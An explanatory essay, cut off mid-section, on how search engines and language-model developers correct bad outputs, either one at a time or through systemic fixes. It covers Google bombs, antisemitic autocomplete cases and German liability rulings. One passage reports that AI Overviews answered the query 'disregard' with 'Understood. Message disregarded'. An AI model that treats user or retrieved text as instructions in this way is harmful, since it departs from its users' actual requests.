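# Patching Embarrassing Outputs One by One: What Search Engines' Record Means for AI Models

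## How search results and model outputs are corrected after release

A search engine finds web pages that match what a person types. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes new text in reply. Both show people text that nobody at the company has read first, and some of it is false or offensive. Search companies have faced public complaints about this since 2004. They have responded to some by removing the one bad output and to others by changing the system that produced it, and people still disagree about which response is right. Developers of language models now make both kinds of correction, so the same debate applies to them if the two kinds of system are similar enough.

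For a time, Google answered the question "How did the Romans tell time at night" with a box about sundials, which don't work in the dark. Google later explained this harmless mistake in a post on how such boxes work. Its system had plenty of pages on how Romans told time in general but few on how they did it at night, so it used the answer to the closest common question. The page it quoted also contained the right answer, water clocks, and Google's box eventually gave that instead.

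Staff could have dealt with the sundial answer by deleting the box for that one question. That would be a patch, a correction aimed at one reported output or a short list of inputs, without changing the process behind it. Engineers could instead have changed when the system falls back on a near match. That would be a systemic fix, a change to the ranking method, training or data intended to correct a whole class of outputs. The patch is quicker and doesn't put good answers at risk, but only the systemic fix helps the next person who asks a common question with an unusual twist.

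The two can look identical from outside, since the sundials are gone either way. *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* (Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues, 2020) points out that search companies also keep their methods mostly hidden, so that people trying to get around them have less to go on. Its five authors all worked at Microsoft, which runs the search engine Bing. Researchers elsewhere have to rely on audits, in which they send a system many planned inputs and record what comes back.

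### Ranked results

Google's programs produce the ordinary list of links by ranking hundreds of billions of pages and other items on many signals. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* lists the words of the query, the relevance and usability of pages, the expertise of sources, and the searcher's location and settings. Each signal's weight depends on the query, so freshness matters more in a search about current news than in a search for a definition.

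Links between pages are another signal. Google still counts PageRank, the link-scoring method it launched with, among its core ranking systems, though the method has changed a lot. Originally, a page's score was a small fixed amount plus a share of the score of every page linking to it. Each linking page split its score evenly among all the pages it linked to. Scores across the web therefore depended on one another.

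The ranking arithmetic has no setting that pairs one query with one page. To remove a bad result, engineers can change how much a signal counts, which reorders the results of a great many other searches, or they can add an exception outside the arithmetic that drops the page. Human judgment also affects results more slowly, through people Google pays to grade them against written guidelines, whom it calls search quality raters. After criticism of some false and offensive answer boxes, Google made a fix that was systemic, even though people did the work by hand. It added more detailed examples of low-quality pages to the raters' guidelines, and reported that this helped its systems recognise searches prone to bad content.

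### Autocomplete

Autocomplete suggests whole queries from the first words typed into a search box, based on other people's searches. The basic step, as Google describes it, is close to a lookup, in which the system finds common completions such as "best star trek series" for "best star trek". It then adjusts for language and place, so a Californian typing "driving test" sees different predictions from someone in Ontario. A query that is suddenly popular can rank above one that is more common over the long run. When someone types something long and rare, there may be no whole query to match, and the system predicts only the last few words.

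An ugly autocomplete suggestion often starts as something many people really typed, but it can also be planted. Hazen and colleagues describe coordinated campaigns that submit the same query in large numbers to push it into the suggestions, which works best where few other people's searches begin the same way.

Automated systems first screen Google's autocomplete predictions for violent, hateful, sexually explicit or otherwise dangerous content. When they miss a prediction, Google's enforcement teams remove it along with closely related variations. People can still type the full query and get the usual results, so a removal means little more than extra typing. Google concedes that its systems filter predictions about people's names especially strictly and may block some predictions that break no policy.

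### Featured snippets

A featured snippet is a passage taken from one web page and shown in a box above the other results as an answer. The sundials appeared in one. Google introduced the format in January 2014. A ranked list has to put something first, but the system can leave out the snippet box if no passage looks good enough.

Google's staff can remove a featured snippet that breaks the rules, often after a user reports it. If a website has many such snippets, Google stops showing any from that site. Neither step affects the ordinary listings, so the same page may still appear there. Google holds featured snippets to stricter rules than the links below them. For instance, snippets on medical or scientific matters of public interest should not contradict expert consensus.

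Some failures can't be fixed by removing a single output. People who searched Google for "are reptiles good pets" and people who searched for "are reptiles bad pets" got answer boxes that contradicted each other, because the system favoured pages that agreed with the wording of the question. A reviewer might approve either passage on its own. Deleting one would still leave the other searchers with a one-sided answer, and the system would still favour pages that agreed with the question. Google was considering showing searchers several answers instead.

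### AI Overviews

An AI Overview is a summary that a language model writes and Google shows at the top of its search results. Google launched the feature in the United States in May 2024, after a year as an opt-in experiment. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) puts its audience at more than two billion people a month.

The system retrieves pages and then writes an answer from them. Google's guidance for website owners gives the example of a person asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model turns the question into several related searches, perhaps one on the best herbicides and another on removing weeds without chemicals. Google's ranking systems fetch pages for these searches, and the model uses them to write an answer with links.

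Either the search or the summary can go wrong. The web may have almost nothing serious on an odd question, a gap that researchers call a data void, which leaves the model with poor material to summarise. The model can also misstate good material. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) describes an overview that linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's own website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but stated that there was no record of his induction. Better ranking would not have prevented this error, because the search had already found the right page.

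In May 2026, a Google search for the single word "disregard" produced an AI Overview that replied "Understood. Message disregarded", according to MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026). The model had treated the query as an instruction, an error that a list of links could not have made. Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) reported that "ignore" and "remember" had a similar effect. Google promised a fix for "action-related queries", a class of inputs rather than one word.

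People can set which kinds of query get an AI overview, tighten the spam rules for the pages that feed it, adjust the safety filters, or act on a single summary that breaks policy. Google says in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that it prefers solutions that help "not just one query" but a broad range of similar ones. It also removes single responses. Google's *AI Overviews*, a May 2024 post about the feature's early errors, mentions both improvements to the algorithms and "established processes" for removing responses that break the rules.

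### How a language model writes, and where a developer can correct it

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are often many billions of numbers. Training adjusts these weights until the model predicts a huge body of text well, and further training pushes the model towards replies that people find useful and acceptable.

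A search company can remove a query from its list of candidate predictions, but an AI model has no list of stored answers to edit. The model produces each answer when a user asks, and the next person to ask the same question may get the same claim in other words. To correct a bad output, a developer can change the program between the model and the user, the text that goes into the model, or the weights.

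An output filter is a separate program that checks a model's text and stops some of it from reaching the user. It is the closest equivalent to removing a prediction from autocomplete, because the model still generates the blocked text but the user no longer sees it. A filter can be as simple as a rule that blocks one phrase, or it can be a second model trained to recognise a category of text.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. A developer can change it quickly because doing so takes no training, and the model's weights stay the same. But a sentence added in response to one complaint goes into every conversation, including the vast majority that have nothing to do with that complaint.

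Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It can change many weights by small amounts. Developers hope the model will apply what it learned to inputs outside those examples, but this generalization also makes the effects of fine-tuning hard to predict.

Weight editing directly changes selected numbers inside the model, called weights, to alter one fact or behaviour. For example, if a company moves its headquarters, an editor would look for the weights that matter most when the model names the city and adjust them so that it names the new one.

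### From one query to a whole topic

In their usual form, these corrections range from patches to systemic fixes. A filter on one phrase is narrow, a system-prompt instruction about one subject is slightly broader, and fine-tuning is much broader. Weight editing is hard to classify because its aim is as narrow as any patch's, but it changes weights that the model also uses to produce other text. In a search engine, by contrast, a correction with a narrow aim generally leaves the underlying system unchanged.

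The order also depends on how each method is used. A filter trained on a broad category may stop far more outputs than a round of fine-tuning on a few dozen examples of one complaint. Hazen and colleagues describe search corrections that vary in breadth in the same way. A moderator can block one exact query, or a rule can suppress any suggestion in which "is" joins a person's name to a word from a list of insults. Some rules are broader still. When they wrote, neither Google nor Bing offered any suggestions after "jews are", "muslims are" or "catholics are". Such a rule blocks harmless completions too, but it is still a patch because it leaves the stored searches behind them unchanged.

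So asking how far a correction reaches is often more useful than asking which of the two names it deserves. Coverage measures this as the share of failure-triggering inputs that no longer cause the failure after the correction. Deleting the sundial box would have fixed the result for one wording of the question, but perhaps not for any other wording.

### What the positions disagree about

People hold roughly three positions on correcting outputs by hand. Some think a search company should change its algorithm and never an individual result. Others think a harmful output should be removed immediately, whatever the engineers do afterwards. Critics of patching argue that removal hides the fault and takes away the pressure to fix it. These positions rest partly on principle, but they also depend on four questions that evidence can help answer.

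1. **Do patches hold?** On a typical day 15 percent of the queries that Google handled were new to it, and no list of past complaints can contain those. Time matters as well as wording, since a later update may bring back a failure that somebody had already corrected.

2. **What do broad fixes break?** A rule aimed at harmful outputs can remove harmless ones, which is false suppression. A change to the whole system can also cause new trouble a long way from the original complaint. Engineers call this a regression, and use the same word when an old failure returns.

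3. **Which failures get fixed?** Companies learn of many bad outputs from the people who see them. Hazen and colleagues found user reports invaluable and the response to them usually prompt, but warned that reports may favour the most conspicuous cases over those that only members of a particular culture would recognise.

4. **Do models behave like search engines here?** The "disregard" replies suggest that they can fail in ways of their own. Other faults carry over. In 2025 Google warned that AI Mode, its more conversational form of search, might give different responses to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?", which is the reptile problem again, this time in a system that writes its answers instead of quoting them.

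## The case for changing the algorithm and never the single result

For years Google's staff said flatly that they did not edit search results by hand. In *Introduction to Google Ranking*, Singhal (2008), who ran the ranking team, listed "no manual intervention" among its three principles. He trusted a method that pooled the judgements people had already made by linking to pages more than he trusted any one employee's opinion. He also thought a bad result often came from a weakness in the algorithm, and that fixing the weakness would improve "an entire class of queries", often in every language.

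Udi Manber, Google's vice-president for search quality, gave Popular Mechanics a third reason the same year, in a remark repeated in The Register's *When algorithms attack, does Google hear you scream?* (2009). His staff had to find the weakness behind a bad result, devise a general solution and test it before launching anything. He said this was slower but "puts a lot more discipline on us" and made the process less biased.

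### The 2004 result for "Jew"

In March 2004 the top Google result for the word "Jew" was Jew Watch, a site that alleged many Jewish conspiracies. David Krane, Google's director of corporate communications, said the company wouldn't move the site. He said in Jewish Journal's *Googling Anti-Semitism* (2004) that "we don't make any tweaks" unless a page breaks the law. But he promised to tell the engineers, whose refinements to the algorithm might change the result.

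Steven Weinstock, a property investor in New York, started an online petition asking Google to remove the site. In his appeal, reproduced by the fact-checking site Snopes, he wrote that Google had told him to collect at least 50,000 names. By late April he claimed 118,316 replies, according to JTA's *Google flap shows Web challenge*. Krane responded that petitions "don't impact Google's ranking technology". Senator Charles Schumer called on Google to retool its results, and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, urged it to flag such sites. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who is Jewish, wrote to the ADL and pledged to re-examine how Google classified websites, but he didn't want to impose his own view on the results. *A Top Google Result for the Holocaust* (Roberts, 2016) quotes a history of the company in which he called doing so "a bad technology practice".

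Google instead put a notice in the advertising space above the results. Its heading was "Offensive Search Results", and it included the line "We're disturbed about these results as well" and a link to a longer explanation. *"Jew" in Wikipedia* (Nunberg, 2012), a message to a mailing list for students of American English, includes much of the text. Google said that antisemites often use the word "Jew", while Jewish organisations are more likely to write "Jewish". Searches for "Judaism" or "Jewish people" brought up good pages, and Google described the result for "Jew" as an anomaly that nobody could have predicted.

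That is a believable account of how the site got there. But Google was still showing people the notice in 2012, which fits badly with the idea that a bad result is a reason to improve the algorithm.

Google's spokesmen also defended the ranking itself as a reflection of "the popular opinion of the Web". In *Web links and search engine ranking* (2006), the information scientist Judit Bar-Ilan checked this claim by reading the pages that linked to the top two results for "jew" in July 2004, Jew Watch and Wikipedia's article on the word. Most of the links came from blogs and discussions, and extremely few expressed any appreciation of the page they pointed to. So the algorithm was counting links as approval when most of the people who made them hadn't meant them that way.

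Many of those links were there because of the row. Daniel Sieradski, who edited a blog called Jewschool, had asked other sites to link the word "Jew" to Wikipedia, and within weeks the article was in first place. Neo-Nazi sites responded with their own linking campaign. Jew Watch also lost its web host for nearly a week, which lowered its ranking further, and JTA reported in late April that the site no longer appeared for the query. By July it was back in the top two. Because Google had declined to edit the result, the ranking depended in practice on which side could organise more links.

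### Google bombs

Sieradski's campaign was a Google bomb, a coordinated effort to make a page rank highly for a phrase by using that phrase in links to it. It works because Google treats the words of a link as a description of the page it points to. Grimmelmann (2008), in *The Google Dilemma*, traces the trick to Adam Mathes, a college student. In 2001 Mathes noticed that a friend's site came first for "Internet rockstar" although the phrase appeared only in other people's links to it. He asked his readers to link to another friend's home page with the words "talentless hack", and within a few weeks that page was the top result for the phrase, which few other pages were competing for.

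The best-known Google bomb dates from December 2003, when opponents of George W. Bush used a few hundred links at most to make the official White House biography the first result for "miserable failure". Google first told the New York Times that the result reflected opinion on the web. When the story revived in 2005, Marissa Mayer, who was in charge of Google's consumer products, called such things pranks and wrote that Google was "reluctant to alter our results by hand". Search Engine Watch's *Googlebombing Now A "Prank" And Not Web's Opinion, Says Google* presents both statements. It also mentions that AOL, which took its search results from Google, had removed the Bush biography by hand, so a patch was possible.

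Waiting for people to lose interest did not reliably end a Google bomb. In *Google bombing from a time perspective*, Bar-Ilan (2007) followed up nine bombs that had succeeded 10 to 40 months earlier and found that six of the target pages still held top positions.

Google changed its algorithm in January 2007 to reduce the effect of many Googlebombs. Moulton and Carattini (2007) explained in *A quick word about Googlebombs* that the pranks had been a low priority because they mostly affected phrases that hardly anyone searched for. But more and more people believed the results were Google's own opinion, or that its staff had written them in by hand. A few employees therefore built an algorithm that analyses the links between pages. Searches for a bombed phrase would now typically return articles about the prank.

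Moulton and Carattini also explained why Google didn't just edit the results. They wrote that their first instinct with any bad result was to look for an automatic solution, because an algorithm can process a lot of data and often works in many languages. They didn't claim to have caught every prank. The full title of a blog post from the same month, *Google kills the political Googlebomb* (2007), ends "well, unless you are French", so the algorithm may have worked unevenly across languages at first.

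The fix also missed a bomb in January 2009, when a search for "failure" led to Barack Obama's White House page, which had inherited the links aimed at Bush. Matt Cutts, a Google engineer who often spoke for the company on spam, explained that Google had two programs. One ran all the time and reduced the effect of known bombs. The other found the bombs, but it had to process Google's whole index, so the company had run it only five or six times in 2008. Cutts says in *Detecting Googlebombs* that staff ran it again after the press coverage, and that it then caught "failure" and "cheerful achievement", a new bomb that a well-wisher had made in Obama's honour.

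Cutts insisted that nobody would have changed anything by hand if the program had missed them. As evidence, he pointed to the previous winter, when the program failed to flag "failure" and Google left a White House page in the results. I find this the most convincing sign that the staff followed their rule, though following it meant leaving up a result they knew was bad.

The repair also didn't cover every wording of the search. A reader commented under the post that "white house failure" still led to Obama's page, as it had to Bush's for two years.

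### The image of Michelle Obama

In November 2009, the first Google Images result for "Michelle Obama" was a racist picture that gave her the features of an ape. The picture then disappeared. Replying to complaints, Google listed three grounds for removing content: a breach of its guidelines for websites, a legal requirement, or a request from the site's owner. Search Engine Roundtable complained in *Google Removed Negative Search Result Michelle Obama, Should They Have?* (2009) that Google hadn't made clear which one applied.

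Google had removed the site with the picture under its guidelines because the site was spreading malicious software, according to BBC News' *Michelle Obama racist image sparks Google apology* (2009). Within days the same picture was back at the top of the results from a different site without malware, and Google left it there. It placed a notice above the picture, as it had for searches for "Jew", and explained that it doesn't remove pages "simply because its content is unpopular or because we receive complaints".

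The picture soon dropped out of the top results again. In eWeek's *The Michelle Obama Google Bomb*, a Google spokesperson said "We did not pull the image" and that the people who posted it had apparently taken it down. Danny Sullivan, a journalist who covers search engines, suspected that Google had also adjusted its algorithm, but the company wouldn't comment. According to a CNN report on MyJoyOnline, the picture was still the first result for "Michelle Obama ape". Google's spokesman Scott Rubin said it was arguably relevant to that query, however offensive, whereas "Michelle Obama" was an innocent search.

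Rubin's distinction is sensible, and deleting the picture outright would have ignored it. But Google removed the racist picture because of a computer virus and let it back in once the virus was gone, so the rule it applied had little to do with what upset people.

### Scale, fairness and the fear of becoming an editor

Singhal (2010) returned to the subject in *This stuff is tough*, published in February 2010, the day after news that the European Commission was looking into competition complaints against Google. He argued that nobody could arrange all the results by hand, because Google answered hundreds of millions of queries a day and had never seen at least 20 percent of them before.

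This is true, but the people who complained about Jew Watch only wanted Google to change one result. Moulton and Carattini estimate that there were fewer than a hundred well-known Google bombs, which is a short list for a company of Google's size. New queries are a good reason to improve the algorithm, but a weak reason to leave a notorious result in place while the engineers work.

The argument from fairness is harder to dismiss. Snopes argued that if Google gave in to one campaign, it would look unfair when it refused the next, and almost any site can offend someone enough to start a campaign. Lauren Weinstein, who ran a long-standing mailing list on privacy, made the same case about the Obama picture in PRIVACY Forum's *Search Integrity* (2009). He thought exceptions for individual results would invite "endless outside pressure" from people with economic, political or religious aims. He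 was happy for Google to remove dangerous sites and obey the law, and he approved of the notices because they gave people context without changing the results.

An algorithm can be even-handed when an employee under pressure may not be. The Google bomb program caught the compliment to Obama as well as the insult. Several readers still accused Google of bias, telling Cutts that the company had tolerated the insult to Bush for years but rushed to protect Obama within days. They had a point about the timing, because staff had run the program in response to publicity, although they then accepted whatever it found.

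Google was also making exceptions all along. In 2002 it cut the PageRank score of Search King, an Oklahoma company, from 8 to 4 on a ten-point scale, apparently because Search King's clients were linking to one another to raise their rankings. When Search King sued, Google's lawyers argued in effect that if anyone had adjusted the score by hand, they'd had a good reason. Google won because the court treated its rankings as protected speech. In April 2004, a Google spokesman said "We're not able to make any manual changes to the results", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Can't Control its Own Engine* (2004). Yet Jew Watch was missing from the French and German versions of Google at the time, as the programmer Seth Finkelstein had noticed, according to the blog post *Joogle, Part 2* (dw, 2004). So Google could change results manually, and had decided not to remove Jew Watch elsewhere.

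Google later worded its position more carefully. Its notice about "Jew" originally said that algorithms "automatically determined" a site's ranking, but by June 2007 Google had changed this to say that rankings relied "heavily" on algorithms. In *The role of humans in Google search*, Cutts (2007) denied that the policy had changed. He said Google had always reserved the right to act manually on spam, for example when someone searches for their own name and gets pornography.

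Singhal argued that removing a site under a published policy is quite different from rearranging results one at a time. The distinction has some merit, because a website's owner can read a rule against malware beforehand and the rule applies whatever the site's politics, while a decision to demote Jew Watch for the word "Jew" would rest on what somebody at Google thought of the site. So Google could honestly defend only a narrower position than "no manual intervention", which was that staff shouldn't change a result merely because people hated it.

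That still leaves Google's fear of becoming an editor, but Grimmelmann, a law professor, thinks Google already was one. Its programmers chose the criteria that put Jew Watch first and could have chosen others, so he doesn't accept that the computers were responsible. Google's lawyers said something similar in court in 2006, when they called PageRank the company's "subjective opinion" of a site's importance. The Register pointed out that Google was still telling the public that PageRank was an "objective measurement". Changing the algorithm still differs from changing a single result, but only in degree. An engineer who adjusts a general rule usually can't foresee every site it will help or hurt, while someone who deletes a page knows exactly which site will be affected.

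### When there is no good page to promote

All of this depends on a better ranking being available. In 2020 people found that a Google Images search for "Jewish baby strollers" returned antisemitic memes. No such product exists, so shops and parents had no reason to publish pictures with those words beside them. Google explained that its system mostly matches the words of a query to the words next to an image, and that the closest matches were hateful pages. Two rival search engines, Bing and DuckDuckGo, also showed the memes, which suggests that the problem wasn't specific to Google's ranking.

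Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft and the researcher danah boyd had already described such gaps, the data voids discussed in the previous section. Their report, summarised in Search Engine Land's *Antisemitic memes in image results highlight vulnerabilities in search*, describes several ways they arise. Some open when news breaks and people search before reporters have written anything reliable. Others form around a term that manipulators have coined or that respectable writers have stopped using. News voids fill by themselves in a few hours or days, but nobody is going to write helpful pages about Jewish baby strollers. Golebiewski and boyd concluded that some voids can't easily be cleaned up unless someone creates new content.

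Reranking can only reorder what exists, so the usual recommendation to fix the algorithm can't solve this case. Google said it had no policy for removing such images and was looking for other ways to show more helpful content. Deleting the memes would have fixed that search, but a marketing specialist soon found similar ones under "Jewish bunk beds", and many other product names could follow the word "Jewish".

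Google bombs had exploited the same kind of gap. The 2007 change may have worked so well partly because journalists and bloggers had by then written plenty about "miserable failure", which gave the algorithm decent pages to show once it discounted the prank links. But publicity could make the stroller results worse, so Search Engine Land's reporter avoided screenshots of the memes, which Google would have indexed as further matches.

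### The same position after AI Overviews

Google repeated its position in December 2016, after a Holocaust-denial page ranked first for a question about whether the Holocaust happened. A representative told Fortune (2016) that the company makes "scalable, systemic changes" and doesn't simply demote individual sites. Google took the same position in May 2024, after its new AI Overviews advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. It wrote that "We don't simply 'fix' queries one by one" and announced more than a dozen technical improvements.

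The answer about eating rocks came from a data void. Hardly anyone had asked "How many rocks should I eat?" before the answer became famous, and one of the few websites that addressed the question belonged to a geological software company that had republished a satirical article. Google can omit an overview, as it can a featured snippet, so its systemic fix for the void was to get better at detecting nonsensical questions and stop showing overviews for them. It also limited the use of satire, and of forum posts where they might offer misleading advice.

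Meanwhile, staff were removing answers. The Verge reported that some of the odd overviews were disappearing soon after people shared them, and a Google spokesperson told The Verge that the company was "taking swift action" to remove overviews on certain queries under its content policies, according to Business Insider. One overview had repeated the long-debunked conspiracy theory that Barack Obama was a Muslim president. The Associated Press reported in *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral*, carried by Value the Markets, that Google fixed that error immediately because it broke the rules, and sought broader improvements for questions like the one about rocks.

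The word "simply" in Google's statement allows for both. Google had much less reason to avoid deleting single answers than in 2004, because it writes the overviews itself. No website owner loses a place in the results when Google deletes an overview, and Google can hardly present its own answer as the opinion of the web. The argument from scale never ruled out removing the worst answers by hand. By Google's count those were rare, since overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries. At that rate, a billion different queries would produce fewer than 150 such answers, few enough for people to delete. The figure doesn't include answers that are wrong without breaking a policy, and Google would still need the engineers to fix those.

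## The case for removing a bad output at once

A bad output keeps doing harm for as long as it stays up. An employee can delete it in an afternoon, while a systemic fix may take months. If an offensive suggestion appears to a thousand people a day and the systemic fix takes three months, about 90,000 more people will see the suggestion unless someone deletes it first. The wait can be much longer. Three years passed between the "miserable failure" prank on George W. Bush and the algorithm that dealt with it. Deleting an output doesn't stop anyone from looking for its cause.

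The argument is strongest for autocomplete, because people see suggestions they never asked for. Hazen and colleagues give the example of someone who types "why do teens" and sees "commit suicide" as a suggested ending. Removal also does little harm here, since it only means some extra typing and no website loses its place in the results. Speed matters too, because some bad suggestions are short-lived, and a fix that took a month might arrive after they had gone. When a politician is in the news, for example, a burst of hostile searches can push an insult into the suggestions, where it stays until the burst is too old for the system to count.

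### "Are Jews evil"

In late 2016 Carole Cadwalladr, a journalist for the British newspaper the Observer, typed "are jews" into Google. According to her account, quoted on an ethics blog at Santa Clara University, Google suggested "are jews a race?", "are jews white?", "are jews christians?" and "are jews evil?". The first suggestion for "are women" was "are women evil", and for "are muslims" it was "are muslims bad".

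The suggestions led to pages that were worse. Most of the results for "are Jews evil" were hostile to Jews, and one was titled "Top 10 major reasons why people hate Jews", according to IBTimes UK's *Google removes 'are Jews evil' suggestion from autocomplete search results*. Cadwalladr wrote that anyone who followed the suggestions and believed what they found would conclude that "Hitler was one of the good guys", as quoted in Fox News' *Google making its search autocompletes less evil*.

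It isn't clear what a quick systemic fix would have looked like. Jonathan Albright, who taught communications at Elon University, had studied how right-wing sites spread their message, and described hundreds of sites linking to one another and using "the same tricks that all websites use". If he was right, engineers had no obvious trick to penalise without also hurting ordinary sites.

Google learned of the suggestions on Friday 2 December, and the Observer published the article that Sunday. By Monday, "are Jews evil" and "are women evil" were gone. A spokesperson said, "We took action within hours of being notified." CBS News' *Google changes its anti-Semitic autocomplete suggestions* (2016) describes checks made that Monday. CBS also noticed that a much milder suggestion, "are women equal to men", no longer appeared.

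But "are Muslims bad" was still there, even though it had the same form as the two suggestions Google removed and a national newspaper had printed all three in the same article. Google's statement, which The Times of Israel's *Google removes ‘are Jews evil’ search suggestion* quotes at length, repeated that suggestions come from what people search for. That doesn't explain why staff would remove two and leave the third.

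Google had already removed antisemitic responses to "Who runs Hollywood?" in 2015. Danny Sullivan, the search journalist, told the Observer he had thought Google stopped offering suggestions about religions altogether in 2011. If he remembered correctly, the 2011 correction either had never covered questions beginning with "are" or had lapsed.

The case supports the argument for speed but also shows its limit. People stopped seeing two of the suggestions within hours, and a change to the algorithm probably couldn't have achieved that so quickly. But the removals did nothing for Muslims, and they left the pages behind the suggestions in place. That same month, Google was still defending systemic changes to its ranked results, so it had one policy for links and another for autocomplete. The difference has a reasonable basis, because links lead to other people's pages while the suggestions come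 from Google itself.

### How a search company finds bad suggestions

Google acted in 2016 because a journalist had found the suggestions. Hazen and colleagues, the Microsoft researchers, describe how a company can find such suggestions earlier. While looking for them, the company aims to build a collection of queries that people have labelled as acceptable or not.

User reports are the simplest way to learn about bad outputs, but search companies would rather find a problem before the public does. So they may also employ red teams, groups of independent workers who try to make the system produce something bad. A red team can discover a whole type of failure that the developers hadn't thought of.

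Staff can then look for patterns in the reports and the testers' findings. Many insults follow a template such as "is [person]" or "[person] is". If staff replace every name with the same placeholder and count the endings, they can find the most common insults and label those first. A complaint about one politician can lead staff to phrases that people use about other people too.

Templates miss queries that mean the same thing in different words. To find these, engineers can represent each query as a list of numbers, called an embedding. They train the embeddings on click records, so that queries get similar numbers when people click similar pages after typing them. Staff then examine the queries closest to ones they already know are bad. The method will probably miss bad queries that are very different from the ones they started with.

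Once the company has enough labelled queries, it can train a model to recognise bad ones and find more. The model scans a large number of unlabelled queries and picks out those it classifies with the least confidence. People label these, engineers retrain the model, and the cycle repeats. This saves a lot of work, because people don't label queries that the model already handles well.

Search results can also help identify bad suggestions. Hazen and colleagues think that a search engine shouldn't suggest any query that leads to, for instance, sites that incite violence or spread malware, even if the query's wording is innocent. Such a check might have caught "are Jews evil" before Cadwalladr did, given the pages it led to.

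Hazen and colleagues describe these methods of searching for failures as often ad hoc and reliant on the designers' intuition, which leaves blind spots. A company that uses all of them will still hear about some failures from the public.

### How it stops them

The quickest tool is a block list, a list kept by hand of terms or whole queries that the system must not show. Blocking the word "scum" to stop insults after people's names would also block "what is pond scum", so search companies list whole queries too. A moderator can add one to the running system as soon as a report comes in.

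A grammar can block more queries, because a few rules cover a very large number of them. Engineers build it by combining a program that recognises people's names with a list of insults and a set of templates, such as "why is [person] so [insult]". Common queries tend to be short, so a grammar accurately catches the most frequent insults, but it often misses longer or more unusual ones. Somebody also has to keep adding to it by hand.

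A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples and can judge new queries. Classifiers catch more bad suggestions than grammars do, but they also block more harmless ones.

Removing one suggestion makes room for another, which may be just as bad. This is why some systems stop offering any suggestions after certain opening words once they detect enough bad ones following those words.

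The researchers see both advantages and drawbacks in block lists of whole queries. The advantages are that the lists work immediately and keep working. When engineers update a classifier, the new version may let through a query that the old one stopped, but a query on the list stays blocked. Google's engineers presented the systemic fix as lasting and the manual edit as a stopgap, yet here the manual edit protects people from a regression caused by a systemic change.

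Hazen and colleagues object that the lists "cannot be generalized easily" and don't scale by themselves. An entry for "are jews evil", for example, has no effect on "are muslims bad".

Some harmful suggestions also look harmless to software. Suggesting "serial killer" followed by a name is defamatory if the person has killed nobody, but reasonable if the person is a convicted murderer. Hazen and colleagues recommend checking such claims against a trusted database of facts, but most private individuals won't be in one. They also mention the false claim that Barack Obama is a Muslim, which typical filters would miss because "Muslim" isn't an offensive word. The company may have no way of knowing that such a suggestion is false until somebody reports it, most likely the person it's about.

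### The German autocomplete ruling

People had been taking Google to court over such suggestions for years. A Belgian court sided with the company in 2007, but a Paris court ruled against it around the end of 2009 for suggesting "fraud" after a firm's name. Kayser-Bril (2020) reviewed these and later cases for the research group AlgorithmWatch in *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation*. In every case, Google argued that the suggestions were automatic and outside its control. Most of the judges weren't persuaded, because Google could remove pornographic suggestions when it wanted to.

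The most detailed answer came from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH, on 14 May 2013. The case concerned a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics, and its founder, whom the court called R.S. In May 2010 he found that typing his name into Google's German site produced the suggestions "R.S. Scientology" and "R.S. Betrug" (fraud). He said that he had no connection with Scientology, that he was not under investigation for fraud, and that no search result linked him to either. He quickly won a temporary injunction, and the suggestions disappeared after Google's German representative received it. But two courts in Cologne rejected his full claim. The second held that users would take the suggestions to mean only that other people had searched for those words, which was true.

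The judges of the higher court disagreed in their ruling, the BGH's *Google “Autocomplete”* (2013). They reasoned that Google designs autocomplete to offer useful combinations, so people expect a suggested word to relate to the name they typed. People would therefore understand the suggestions as a claim that R.S. was connected with Scientology or fraud. Jordans (2013), in *German court orders changes to Google search hints*, quotes the court's phrase in English as "a factual link". The judges also held that the suggestions were Google's own content, since Google's program had put the words together. Google's spokesmen had said nearly the opposite about Jew Watch, describing the ranking as the opinion of the web.

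Even so, the court didn't make Google liable for every false suggestion. It saw nothing wrong with developing or running the software, and blamed Google only if it had failed to take adequate precautions. Google didn't have to check its suggestions in advance, which the judges thought would make the feature impossible or unreasonably difficult to run. They accepted that a filter might be necessary for something like child pornography, but no filter could anticipate every false claim about every person. Google's duty to check began when it learned of a violation, and from then on it had to prevent such violations.

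The BGH sent the case back to Cologne, where the outcome depended largely on how Google had responded to each complaint. Raab (2014), in *Google Obliged to Delete “Autocomplete” Entries*, summarises the appeal court's decision of 8 April 2014. Google had quickly removed "Betrug", so it had met its duty and R.S. had no further claim over that word. But it had refused to remove "Scientology". R.S. had asked by email on 4 May 2010, and nine days later Google replied that the searches were "automatically created" and that it couldn't meet individual requests. The court granted an injunction against that suggestion but denied compensation because it didn't consider Google seriously at fault.

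Google replied with a version of its policy on search results, but that defence failed for autocomplete. A duty that begins with a complaint favours removing single outputs, because the complaint names one suggestion and Google can meet the duty by deleting it. If engineers had spent the same months changing autocomplete to avoid accusations of fraud in general, Google could still have been held liable until the suggestion about R.S. disappeared. A block list also helps meet the duty to prevent a repeat, because it keeps a blocked query from reappearing after the next update.

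The ruling gave Google much less reason to look for similar suggestions about people who hadn't complained. It also rested on the rights of a named man and his company, so it's hard to see who could have used it against the suggestion "are Muslims bad", which names nobody.

### When the answer is newly written

In 2026 a court in Munich considered whether the same rule applied to Google's AI Overviews. Autocomplete had suggested the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) after the name of a publishing house. When someone chose that search on 20 January, the overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. On 26 January the same search produced much the same accusation in different words. The model had mixed up the publisher with other businesses, and none of the linked pages connected them.

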